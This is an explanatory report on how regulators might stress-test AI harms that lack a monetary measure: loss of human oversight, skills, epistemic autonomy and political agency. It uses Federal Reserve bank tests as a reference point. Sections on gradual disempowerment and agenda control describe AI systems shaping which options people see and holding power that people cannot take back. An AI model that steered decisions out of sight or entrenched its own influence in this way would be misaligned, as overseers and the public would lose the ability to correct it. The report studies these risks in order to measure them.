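# Scoring stress tests for AI harms that have no monetary measure

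## How a bank stress test produces one number, and which AI harms have none

A stress test estimates how a bank, an institution or a society would fare in a specified scenario that is severe but plausible. Bank regulators made the method familiar after the financial crisis of 2007–09. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act requires the Federal Reserve to test large banks every year. The test produces a number for each bank, which is the capital it would have left at the worst point of an imagined recession, relative to the risks it carries. A bank whose number is too low has to increase its capital.

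Regulators have begun to plan similar stress tests for artificial intelligence. Some of the harms they fear could be measured in money, such as a cyberattack that stops payments or a crash in the shares of AI companies. They also fear losses that have no monetary measure. People who rely on AI systems for years may become worse at supervising them and lose the skills to work without them. They may stop forming beliefs by their own reasoning, or lose influence over how they are governed. Nobody has a unit for adding up these losses, so a test of them cannot produce one number as a bank test does.

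### From a recession to a ratio

In June 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) published stress test results for 32 large banks. The calculation starts with a scenario, which lists economic variables and the path each one takes. In this one, US unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, and real GDP shrinks by 4.6% from peak to trough. House prices fall by 30%, commercial property by 39% and shares by 58%. The scenario lasts nine quarters, from the start of 2026 to early 2028. It is deliberately harsh rather than a forecast, and the Federal Reserve applies the same scenario to every bank.

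Models then turn these conditions into losses on the things each bank owns. According to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), the 32 banks together lose $708 billion, of which $625 billion comes from loans. Credit cards alone account for $203 billion, or 17.1% of balances, while ordinary first mortgages lose only 1.5%. But banks keep earning during a recession, and the test credits them for it. Over the nine quarters the sum looks like this:

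| All 32 banks, nine quarters | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue after running costs | 719.0 |
| Money set aside for bad loans | −634.7 |
| Trading and counterparty losses | −37.1 |
| Losses on securities | −6.5 |
| Other losses | −39.5 |
| Income before tax | 1.2 |

(The money set aside is about $10 billion more than the loan losses, because banks must also keep an adequate reserve at the end of each quarter.)

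Income, after tax and a standard assumption about payouts to investors, changes a bank's capital. The measure that matters most is the CET1 ratio:

CET1 ratio = common equity tier 1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Common equity tier 1 is a bank's highest-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, which absorbs losses while the bank stays open. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's assets, adjusted so that risky ones count for more than safe ones.

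The 32 banks started with a combined ratio of 12.8% on about $12.6 trillion of risk-weighted assets, so each percentage point is worth roughly $126 billion. The ratio falls to its low of 11.2% in the fourth quarter of the scenario, a loss of about $200 billion of capital, and recovers to 12.7% by the end. The banks more or less break even over the whole period, as the table shows, but the test result is the lowest ratio because a bank that runs out of capital in the fourth quarter would fail before the recovery.

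The last step is to compare each bank's ratio with the hurdle rate, which it must stay above throughout the scenario. Here the hurdle rate is 4.5%, a minimum that regulators set by rule. All 32 banks passed. First Citizens came closest to the minimum, with a low of 6.7%.

### What the single unit makes possible

Measuring every loss in dollars lets supervisors add up losses as different as an unpaid credit card balance, a drop in a bond's value and a lawsuit. The Federal Reserve subtracts $211 billion for operational events such as fraud, litigation and computer failures when it calculates revenue. If an AI system caused an expensive outage, the cost would fit into the existing calculation without any change.

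Dollars also make banks comparable. Synchrony, a big credit card lender, loses 20.7% of its loans in the scenario, the worst rate of any bank in the test, but its capital ratio only falls from 12.6% to 12.5% because its revenue is so high. First Citizens loses only 8.6% of its loans, yet its ratio drops by 4.5 percentage points. Loan losses alone would not show which bank's capital ratio falls further.

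With a minimum to compare against, the ratio yields a pass or a fail. Outsiders can argue with the models, but once they have the projected ratio they can check the verdict themselves. (The Federal Reserve could for some years also object to a bank's capital plan on qualitative grounds, whatever its ratio.)

Finally, the shortfall shows how much capital a bank needs to add. A hypothetical bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets whose ratio bottoms out at 4.0% is half a percentage point below the 4.5% minimum, so it needs another $1 billion. In practice, the Federal Reserve requires banks to hold this capital in advance. As its *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) explains, each bank must hold the 4.5% minimum plus a "stress capital buffer" of at least 2.5%, which depends partly on its test results. The largest global banks must also hold a surcharge. DB USA, the American arm of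 Deutsche Bank, has a buffer of 11.5%, for a total of 16%, while American Express needs a total of 7%. The June 2026 results did not change these buffers, because the Federal Reserve's board had voted to freeze them until 2027, when it can use models that reflect public comments.

### Four losses without a price

**Human oversight** is people's ability to notice, question and overrule what an AI system does. An insurance clerk who reviews an AI system's decisions on claims, for an employer that rewards speed, might read the files in the first month. A year later, the clerk might approve every decision within seconds and so could sign a wrongful refusal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI systems, lists this kind of productivity target among the things that undermine oversight.

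The pattern also appears often in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study that maps the risks of AI agents at work. Some 1,420 of its scenarios, 17% of the total, describe workers who stop questioning, checking or independently judging what the agent produces. This suggests that the problem is common across many kinds of job, although the figure does not measure how many real workers have stopped checking.

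**Skills** are what people can still do to an acceptable standard without the AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which found that doctors in Poland detected fewer precancerous growths in unaided colonoscopies after AI assistance had become routine in their clinics.

Loss of skills and loss of oversight are hard to separate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect earlier work on automation to today's AI agents in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and argue that long use of AI wears down the mental capacities that reliable oversight requires. If they are right, adding separate scores for the two harms may count part of the same loss twice.

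**Epistemic autonomy** is people's ability to form and revise beliefs by their own reasoning and from sources they can check. Someone who reads an AI summary of a medical controversy and then asks the same assistant whether the summary is fair has not checked anything. The loss is hard to price partly because the resulting belief may well be true, in which case there may be no error to correct and no damage to claim for.

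**Political agency** is people's ability to influence collective decisions and to reverse them. Suppose a city hands the allocation of school places to an AI system and lets go of the staff who did it. Parents can still vote out the council, but the new council has nobody who knows how to run the process any other way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how delegation in general may reduce human influence if dependence grows and the practical options for contesting or replacing the systems disappear. Anderson, Bengio and colleagues (2026) identify seven ways in which AI could cause failures in social and political institutions, which they distinguish from questions about a model's own reliability. In the school example, parents would have no practical way to replace the system even if its allocations were perfectly accurate.

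Surveys of AI risk tend to put most harms to human agency under one heading. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, that heading is "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes both the delegation of key decisions and people becoming "cognitively enfeebled". This works well enough for ranking broad categories of risk but is too coarse for a stress test, because a hospital might keep its override procedures in good order while its doctors' skills decline, and the two problems need different fixes. One anonymous expert in the study pointed to losses of more than $10,000 by 2025 from uses of AI that erode agency, but that figure covers only the resulting losses and puts no value on the agency itself.

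These harms also stay off balance sheets because they can fall on workers rather than on the employer. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* finds that the risks concentrate in the organisation when agents replace workers, but shift onto the workers when agents assist them. The employer's accounts may look fine, or even improve, while its staff lose the ability to judge their own work.

### How the losses could build up without a costly event

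All of this would matter less if weakened oversight or lost skills reliably led to expensive accidents, because a bank-style test could then detect them through the accidents. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known argument that they might not. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that needs its citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, for example, has to keep them reasonably content. As AI takes over the work, people lose this second source of influence, and the first weakens too. Each system can then drift away from what people want, and drift in one increases drift in the others, such as when companies use economic power to obtain favourable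 laws. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. On this argument, that can happen without an AI system seizing power and without any single disaster. Each replacement of people by AI may even save money, so the economy can look healthy while human influence shrinks.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that such scenarios are plausible because their feedback only ever makes things worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas history suggests there would be organised resistance, open conflict and trends that reverse. This is a good objection to treating the end point as likely. It is a weaker objection to a stress test, which needs a severe and plausible scenario and could include resistance as one of the things that helps people recover.

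*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a temporary loss of control does not establish a permanent one. Anyone who concludes that human agency is permanently lost must explain why people could not restore it. The bank test can record this difference because it reports both a low point (11.2%) and an end point (12.7%). A test of human agency needs both measurements too, to distinguish losing a skill that staff can relearn in six months from losing one that nobody is left to teach.

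### What authorities have tested so far

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have run a stress test scored on these four harms, and the closest exercises measure something else.

Britain has the most activity. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority ran no AI-specific cyber or market stress tests (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Breeden replied for the Bank in April that it was already using scenario analysis to study how AI might affect the economy and financial markets, and was working AI scenarios into its cyber and operational tests (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Bank was also studying whether AI trading agents might all react alike to a shock and make it worse. None of this work covers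 whether people keep their skills or their influence.

In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that AI was one option for the Bank's next exercise covering the whole financial system, but that the Bank had not decided. In November, the Bank confirmed that its 2027 operational resilience test will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how firms respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services.

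A stress test for AI harms that have no monetary measure is unlikely to produce anything like a capital ratio. The Bank of England already runs a stress test for disruption without reducing the results to a single number. Its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page describes the exercise as exploratory and voluntary, and the Bank publishes its findings by theme. One finding from the 2024 round was that firms needed to better understand their own role in financial stability.

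Financial authorities pay attention to weak human control of AI because of what it might do to finance. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, and classifies the problem as a cyber and operational risk. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, list overreliance and excessive trust among the features of AI that can aggravate financial risks. They also mention a possible loss of human control and "extreme societal dependency" as things that could amplify those risks.

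The nearest precedent for political agency comes from elections. In January 2025, the German regulator worked with the European Commission to run what they called a stress test ahead of the federal elections. The participants included representatives of Google, Meta, TikTok and X, who worked through several fictitious scenarios with public authorities and civil society groups (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025). The test aimed to see whether platforms were ready to deal with risks to civic discourse and the electoral process, according to the European Commission's *German Digital Services Coordinator tests platforms’ readiness under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The Commission had held a similar test before the 2024 European elections. A platform can do well in such an exercise without voters gaining or losing any influence over what their government does.

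Canada's Privy Council Office tried a looser format in spring 2025, when it co-hosted a day of AI scenarios with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes the findings as preliminary and as a basis for more detailed planning.

### Which arithmetic a rating allows

One way to fill the gap is to have experts rate each harm from 1 to 5 and average the ratings. Whether the average is meaningful depends on the type of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens defined the standard types in 1946, and three of them matter here.

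An **ordinal scale** gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show that one runner beat another but not by how much. With ordinal ratings, we can tell which of two outcomes is worse, find the median rating, or count how many ratings are 4 or higher. Adding or averaging the ratings can mislead, because the gaps between them have no known size.

When experts' ratings are averaged, the ranking can depend on which numbers label the steps of the scale. For example, suppose experts rate two hospitals on two harms, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Hospital A gets a 1 and a 4, for an average of 2.5. Hospital B gets two 3s, for an average of 3, and so looks worse. Relabeling the five steps as 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20 preserves their order, which is all the experts supplied, but Hospital A now averages 5.5 and looks worse than Hospital B, which still averages 3.

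An **interval scale**, such as temperature in Celsius, has steps of equal size but an arbitrary zero. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30, so it makes sense to subtract or average temperatures. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the ratio depends on where the scale puts zero. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees.

A **ratio scale** adds a true zero, as weight does. A four-kilogram object is twice as heavy as a two-kilogram one in any unit, and all ordinary arithmetic works. Bank capital is also on a ratio scale. Zero means no capital is left, and a CET1 ratio of 12% is twice one of 6%.

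Some AI harms can be measured on a ratio scale. If a supervisor hides 20 known errors in a pile of files, a reviewer who finds 10 has found twice as many as a colleague who finds 5. But an expert's verdict that citizens have suffered a "serious" loss of political agency is ordinal, even if someone records it as a 4.

Even if every harm had a good ratio scale, the harms would not share a common unit. Weight and time are both measured on ratio scales, but nobody can add three kilograms to two hours. Banks can add different kinds of losses because a bad loan and a broken computer both cost money. But no market sets an exchange rate between ten missed errors and a council that cannot reverse a decision.

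## Choosing an indicator for each harm

Scoring the four losses requires an indicator for each, something observable that gets worse when the loss does. Banks already have indicators such as missed loan payments, which are recorded and which everyone agrees are bad for the lender. Losses of oversight or political agency are harder to observe, and the easiest figures to collect mostly describe how much people use AI.

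### Why AI use is not the same as loss

Two AI companies published figures in autumn 2026 that look relevant. Anthropic told US securities regulators that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Each engineer also contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing. Google DeepMind's figure seems to suggest less automation. About 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also finds that humans remain involved, although AI is automating some parts of the research.

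The percentages for Anthropic and Google DeepMind measure different things. One measures who wrote the code, and the other measures whether a person took part, so both could be true of the same company. Across Google, for example, AI generates 75% of new code and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The percentages therefore don't show that people at Anthropic have mostly lost control of their software or that people at Google DeepMind have kept it.

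Neither percentage measures control. An engineer who writes no code by hand may still decide what to build and reject bad designs. Another might type a one-line instruction and accept whatever comes back, and a company could reasonably count that as human steering. To tell them apart, a supervisor would need to know how much bad code each rejects and whether each could repair the software without the AI.

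A stress test that treats AI use as loss can show improvement while the harm is getting worse. Suppose the scenario is a six-week AI outage. The share of code written by AI drops to zero on the first day, so the indicator would show a complete recovery just when a team that depends on AI is in the most trouble.

Figures on AI use are still worth collecting as a measure of exposure. A bank's credit card balances show how much it could lose, and the Federal Reserve separately estimates what share of them won't be repaid. The share of work that passes through AI corresponds to the balances.

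*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on an online forum, criticizes many existing proposals for relying on adoption figures. It argues that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense. It suggests supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with the people who use the AI. It also proposes signs closer to actual loss of power: people become less able to predict what a system will do, report feeling disempowered, or rubber-stamp its decisions.

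### Signs of weak oversight and lost skill

The post illustrates prediction with an artist. Someone who can realise a particular vision for a piece has more power over it than someone who prompts an AI and picks from the results. A stress test could apply the same idea to the insurance clerk from the previous section by having the clerk predict the AI system's decisions on 20 claims before seeing them. If the clerk gets 18 right one year and 12 right the next, either the clerk understands the system less well or the system has become harder to understand, and both are bad for oversight. The score needs to be compared with what the clerk could get by guessing. If the system approves 16 of the 20 claims, a clerk who knows nothing about it can score 16 by always predicting approval.

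Rubber-stamping should show up in how people respond to the AI's recommendations. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), published by the American research institute RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often humans override an AI, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI handles one task or many.

The override rate is the most tempting of these, because many organisations could calculate it from their records. But it depends on two things at once. Leaving aside cases where people wrongly overrule a correct decision, it works like this:

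override rate = share of AI decisions that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that people catch

A clerk's override rate doesn't show how well the clerk catches an AI's errors unless the supervisor knows how many errors there were. Suppose the AI gets 10% of claims wrong and the clerk catches half of the errors, so the clerk overrides 5% of decisions. After an update, the AI gets only 2% wrong and the clerk catches every error. The override rate has dropped to 2%, although the clerk has become twice as good at finding errors. The rate would also be 2% if the AI had not improved and the clerk had caught only a fifth of its errors. This is why supervisors use seeded-error tests, in which they plant the errors themselves and so know how many there are.

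Decision time is better evidence of careless review than of careful review. A clerk who approves a 30-page file in five seconds has not read it, but one who takes ten minutes may have read it carefully or spent the time on something else.

All of these measures focus on the reviewer. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that testing overseers tends to catch failures that are easy to set up, and misses those that come from the institution. Staff may notice a problem and keep quiet because they worry about liability, or report it and wait months for a response. A supervisor could measure some of this by recording how many reported errors led to a correction and how long each correction took.

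For skills, the natural indicator is how well people do the work without AI. Choosing which skills to test is harder. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They accept that this person has lost a skill but don't count it as disempowerment, because in their view the loss matters only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, work out what they value or act on those values. A stress test should also test skills that people would need if the AI failed. Celestial navigation could therefore be irrelevant for a driver but quite important for a naval officer whose scenario includes the loss of satellites.

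### Counting who can carry a decision

Political agency is harder to observe because it belongs to groups. A council's members could all be skilled and attentive and still have no say. The most developed proposal for measuring political agency is in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), which builds on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

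The central idea is a **decisive coalition**, a group that can settle a decision if its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

The model has three routes by which people lose agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people have a role in the decision. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power and so change which groups are decisive. In AI agenda control, an AI system shapes which options reach the people who decide.

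For example, a committee of five people might allocate a city's school places by majority vote. Any three members can carry a decision, so the committee has 10 minimal coalitions, one for each way to choose three people from five, each made up entirely of humans.

The city then gives two AI systems a vote each. A majority is now four votes out of seven, which makes 35 minimal coalitions. Of these, 5 consist only of people, 20 consist of three people and one AI system, and 10 consist of two people and both AI systems. Each person still has a vote, but three people who agree can no longer be sure of winning. If the five people split three to two, the smaller side can win if both AI systems vote with it.

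The table adds two variations, in which two of the people leave the committee.

| Committee, deciding by majority | Size of a minimal coalition | Number of minimal coalitions | All human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 people and 2 AI systems | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| 3 people and 2 AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 people | 2 | 3 | 3 |

One metric is not enough to track changes in the minimal coalitions. When AI systems replace two of the original five people, the number and size of the coalitions stay the same, and only their membership changes. When two people leave and nobody replaces them, every coalition still consists only of people, but the number of coalitions falls from 10 to 3.

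The count of 35 also depends on the two AI systems voting independently. If both run on the same model and always vote alike, the 20 coalitions with only one AI system can't form. Of the remaining 15, the AI pair belongs to 10 and each person belongs to 8. The human members may not be fully independent either, and coalition counts don't measure any such dependence. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that when many people rely on a few similar models, their agreement can come from the models' shared tendencies more than from shared evidence.

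Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. For example, every decision might require the agreement of one AI system and the company that runs it, while everyone else's preferences make no difference. A supervisor can't identify a disaster from the number of coalitions alone and has to look at who is in them, because a five-person committee that must agree unanimously also has just one minimal coalition.

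Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might be unable to leave a state in which AI systems hold the power. The systems would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the expertise to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be expensive and complicated. These are reasons to take that state seriously, but the model doesn't establish how likely any real institution is to reach it. A stress test can more usefully measure how far a scenario moves an institution towards it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the human membership of decisive coalitions over time and checking whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if it had to. They also want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas.

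This approach lets the supervisor apply a scenario on paper. If the scenario gives two AI systems a vote, the new counts follow from the voting rules. The approach works less well where there is no clear rule. For example, if a minister formally decides alone but always signs what an AI adviser drafts, it is debatable whether the adviser belongs to the decisive coalition.

### Finding out who chose the options

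Agenda control can leave the coalition counts untouched. Suppose the original committee of five people has to choose between three plans for allocating school places, and an AI assistant without a vote prepares the meetings. The members rank the plans like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | A | B | C |
| Two members | B | C | A |
| One member | C | A | B |

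Plan A beats plan B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. No plan beats both of the others, so the result depends on the order of the votes. If the assistant schedules B against C first, B wins and then loses to A. If A faces B first, C wins overall, and if A faces C first, B wins overall. The assistant can therefore obtain any of the three plans by choosing the schedule, even though every vote is fair and all 10 minimal coalitions still consist of humans.

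Leaving out an option is simpler and works even when the members' preferences are not circular. Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible", because people never learn about the options the AI excluded.

This could realistically happen in a public consultation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how AI lets one person submit thousands of plausible comments on a proposed regulation, more than officials can read. The agency can use AI to sort the comments, but then the sorting system influences whose comments officials read.

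Moon and Boudreaux recommend developing benchmarks that measure when AI systems shape the available options, and RAND is working on what Boudreaux calls "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making. In the meantime, a supervisor could examine the options a system rejected. If an AI system shortlists 10 of 200 proposals, officials who haven't seen the shortlist could review a random 40 of the 190 rejected ones. If they judge that 4 of the 40 deserved a place, that suggests the system rejected about 19 good proposals in total. Human sorters would also reject some good proposals, so the fair comparison is with the number that a second group of officials would have rejected. This audit can't find options that the system never generated.

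### What 1.5 million conversations reveal about beliefs

*Who's in Charge?* provides the largest set of observations on epistemic autonomy. It shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, which the previous section cited for the argument that people could lose influence without any single disaster. That argument is about whole societies, while the new study looks at people in individual conversations.

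Sharma and colleagues consider a person **situationally disempowered** to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into giving nature less weight than they really think it deserves, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

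The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A smaller Claude model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation for three kinds of risk. The levels run from none to severe:

| Level | Distorted beliefs | Distorted value judgements | Distorted actions |
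|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | The AI lets a minor factual error pass | The user sometimes asks what the AI thinks about values | The user asks for advice on minor decisions |
| Moderate | The AI supports a questionable belief | The AI becomes the judge of right and wrong | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions |
| Severe | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

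The most common severe rating was for risk of distorted beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above 1 in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

The reliability of these rates depends on the model that did the rating. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A rater who called every conversation mild would be within one level of the human on everything except the severe cases, which matter most here. The first filter also missed about 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

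These ratings describe the *potential* for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor. A doctor controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about the illness, so the potential for harm is large, but a good doctor acts in the patient's interest. A transcript usually doesn't show what the user really values or what the user did afterwards.

The researchers therefore also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as users who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that the AI had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, and detected no cases for value judgements. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never come back to tell it. (It would be wrong to divide 0.048% by 0.076% and conclude that 63% of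 the severe cases led to harm. The researchers checked for harm in moderate cases too.)

The average rate can also change when the mix of conversations changes, even if the risk to autonomy in each kind of conversation stays the same. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Suppose half of a chatbot's conversations are personal, with a rate of 8%, and half are technical, with a rate of 1%. The average is 4.5%. If technical conversations grow to 80% of the total, the average falls to 2.4%. A stress test should therefore report the categories separately.

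The bigger problem for this report is that Sharma and colleagues deliberately measure outcomes, while epistemic autonomy is an ability. Someone who accepts an accurate AI summary of a medical controversy but has no idea how to check it would get a rating of "none". Privacy restrictions also limited the study to single conversations, so it couldn't follow one person for a year to see whether they stopped consulting other sources. The study is better evidence of how often chatbots mislead people than of how well people can reason without them.

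### Measuring power in bits

Some researchers have tried to define human power directly, with a formula. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, base theirs on how many different goals a person could attain. They don't try to find out which goals the person actually has. For each possible goal, they estimate the person's chance of attaining it, with a discount for delay. Then they combine the chances:

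power = log₂ (sum of each chance raised to the power ζ)

The parameter ζ (zeta) sets how much weight the measure gives to reliability, and Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. Power is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the effective number of attainable goals. A person who can attain any one of eight goals for certain has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If an unreliable AI system cuts the chance of attaining each goal to one half, each goal contributes only (1/2)² = 1/4, the sum falls from 8 to 2, and the person's power falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

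An older measure, called "empowerment", is the amount of information a person's actions can carry about what happens next. It can overstate the power of people who don't understand what they are doing. In the forum post's example, an AI gives you a remote control to the universe without telling you what the buttons do. Eight buttons with eight different effects would score 3 bits on the older measure. Heitzig and Potham's measure can take the person's ignorance into account because it includes a model of how people really behave.

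They also propose a way to combine many people's power into one score that penalises inequality. With the inequality parameter set to 1, two people with 3 bits of power each get a combined score of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the total is still 6 bits, but the score drops to about 0.9.

Measuring power in bits is attractive because it could in principle provide a common unit for what a worker, a voter and a patient have each lost. But the calculation needs a list of possible goals, a model of how the world works and a model of how people behave in it. The list alone can change the result. If we split each of the eight goals into two versions that the person can equally well attain, power rises from 3 bits to 4, although the person's life is the same. Heitzig and Potham designed the measure as an objective for AI agents and leave large-scale estimation to a companion paper. For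 now, it may help a supervisor think clearly about a small, well-defined system, such as a booking process with a fixed set of choices, but nobody could use it to score a city.

### Asking people whether they depend on AI

A survey doesn't require any of those models. Researchers can ask employees whether they find their work harder without AI, or ask citizens whether they could still change a decision they disliked. They can also ask people what they value, which they can't reliably infer from a transcript or a formula.

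People may not notice that they are losing agency to AI, or may enjoy it. In *Who's in Charge?*, users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. Boudreaux thinks that losing agency to AI could feel like "a convenience, a relief". He also says that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now build apps, but he worries about accepting whatever the model gives him. A survey question about whether he feels more or less in control would combine this gain and this worry into one answer.

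Questions about specific events are more useful than questions about feelings. A supervisor can compare the answers to "When did you last overrule the system?" and "When did you last do this task without it?" with records. "Do you check the AI's work carefully?" leaves each respondent to decide what "carefully" means. Answers on a scale from "never" to "always" are ordinal, so the supervisor should count how many people gave each answer rather than average the answers.

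Self-reports are most informative when the same people are also tested. If 90% of a team say they could work without the AI but only half manage it in a drill, the gap is also a finding, because the team is unlikely to prepare for a problem it doesn't know it has.

### Tests for an indicator

An indicator has to respond to the scenario. A statistic that only describes past behaviour may be worth monitoring, but it can't be the result of a stress test. The Federal Reserve has models that link a recession to loan losses, but few models link a scenario to human abilities, so the supervisor often has to create the conditions in a drill, for example by switching off the AI for a day.

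The indicator also needs a baseline, preferably from before people came to rely on the AI. Many organisations have already missed that chance. If a hospital first tests its doctors after three years of AI use and their scores then hold steady, it can't tell whether their skills declined and then levelled off or never declined at all. A comparison with similar staff who don't use the AI can help, if the two groups were alike to begin with.

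The indicator must also distinguish delegation that people chose from ability that they lost. A manager who lets AI approve expenses has delegated the work if she could take it over again, but if she no longer knows the rules, she has lost the ability to do it. The records may look identical in both cases until someone asks her to take the work back, so the indicator probably needs to include some attempt to do that.

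Finally, the supervisor must be able to measure the indicator again in the same way. This is especially hard when an AI model does the measuring. If a newer model replaces Claude Opus 4.5 as the rater, the rate of severe conversations may change because the new model is stricter. The supervisor can check for this by having both models rate the same old conversations. People can also learn to satisfy an indicator. Clerks who know their employer is tracking overrides could meet the target by overruling a few trivial decisions each week.

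With these tests in mind, a reasonable first selection might look like this:

| Loss | Indicator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and time until someone corrects them | Reviewers may be more alert if they expect a test |
| Skills | Quality of work without AI, compared with an earlier result | Often no result from before AI |
| Epistemic autonomy | Share of false claims that people identify using sources they find themselves | A short exercise may not reflect everyday habits |
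| Political agency | Membership of decisive coalitions, a check of rejected options, and the time needed to reverse a decision | Informal influence is hard to count |

The indicator for epistemic autonomy is the least established of these. It would measure how well people can find the false summaries in a mixture of true and false AI summaries without using an assistant. That tests whether they can still check a claim. Finding out whether they do so in ordinary life would probably take a survey.

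## Converting the harms to money or to a shared severity scale

The indicators give a supervisor four results in different units, such as the share of planted errors caught and the number of weeks needed to reverse a decision. Adding them up requires converting them to a common unit. Economists already put monetary values on things that nobody sells, including a lower risk of death, and risk analysts have built scales that cover deaths, lost jobs and riots together.

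### The case for a price

A hospital that spends $2 million on an AI system instead of on training has already traded skill for money, and so has a city that saves $500,000 a year by laying off the people who allocated school places. In each case somebody decided the saving was worth the loss, whether or not they wrote down a figure for the loss. Writing one down at least lets other people dispute it.

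US air pollution policy shows that regulators can make decisions without putting a monetary value on a harm. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped calculating the monetary value of the lives its clean air rules save by cutting fine particles and ozone, because it considered its past valuations too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency kept making rules, and it used the new approach in one that weakened limits on power plant turbines, as OPB's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reported.

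W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's system for pricing health risks, called it "unprecedented" to value expected lives saved at zero, according to Planet Detroit. The EPA replied, in a statement carried by The Republic, that declining to price health is not the same as ignoring it. An official can indeed take deaths seriously without pricing them, but the costs to companies are still in dollars, and outsiders can no longer check how much weight the deaths received.

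### What people accept for a small risk

The EPA had used a figure of roughly $11.7 million per life, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). Economists call this the **value of a statistical life**. It comes from how people trade money against small risks, not from what anyone would pay to save a particular person. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year in return for $1,170 more pay. We would expect one extra death among them, and together they would receive $11.7 million.

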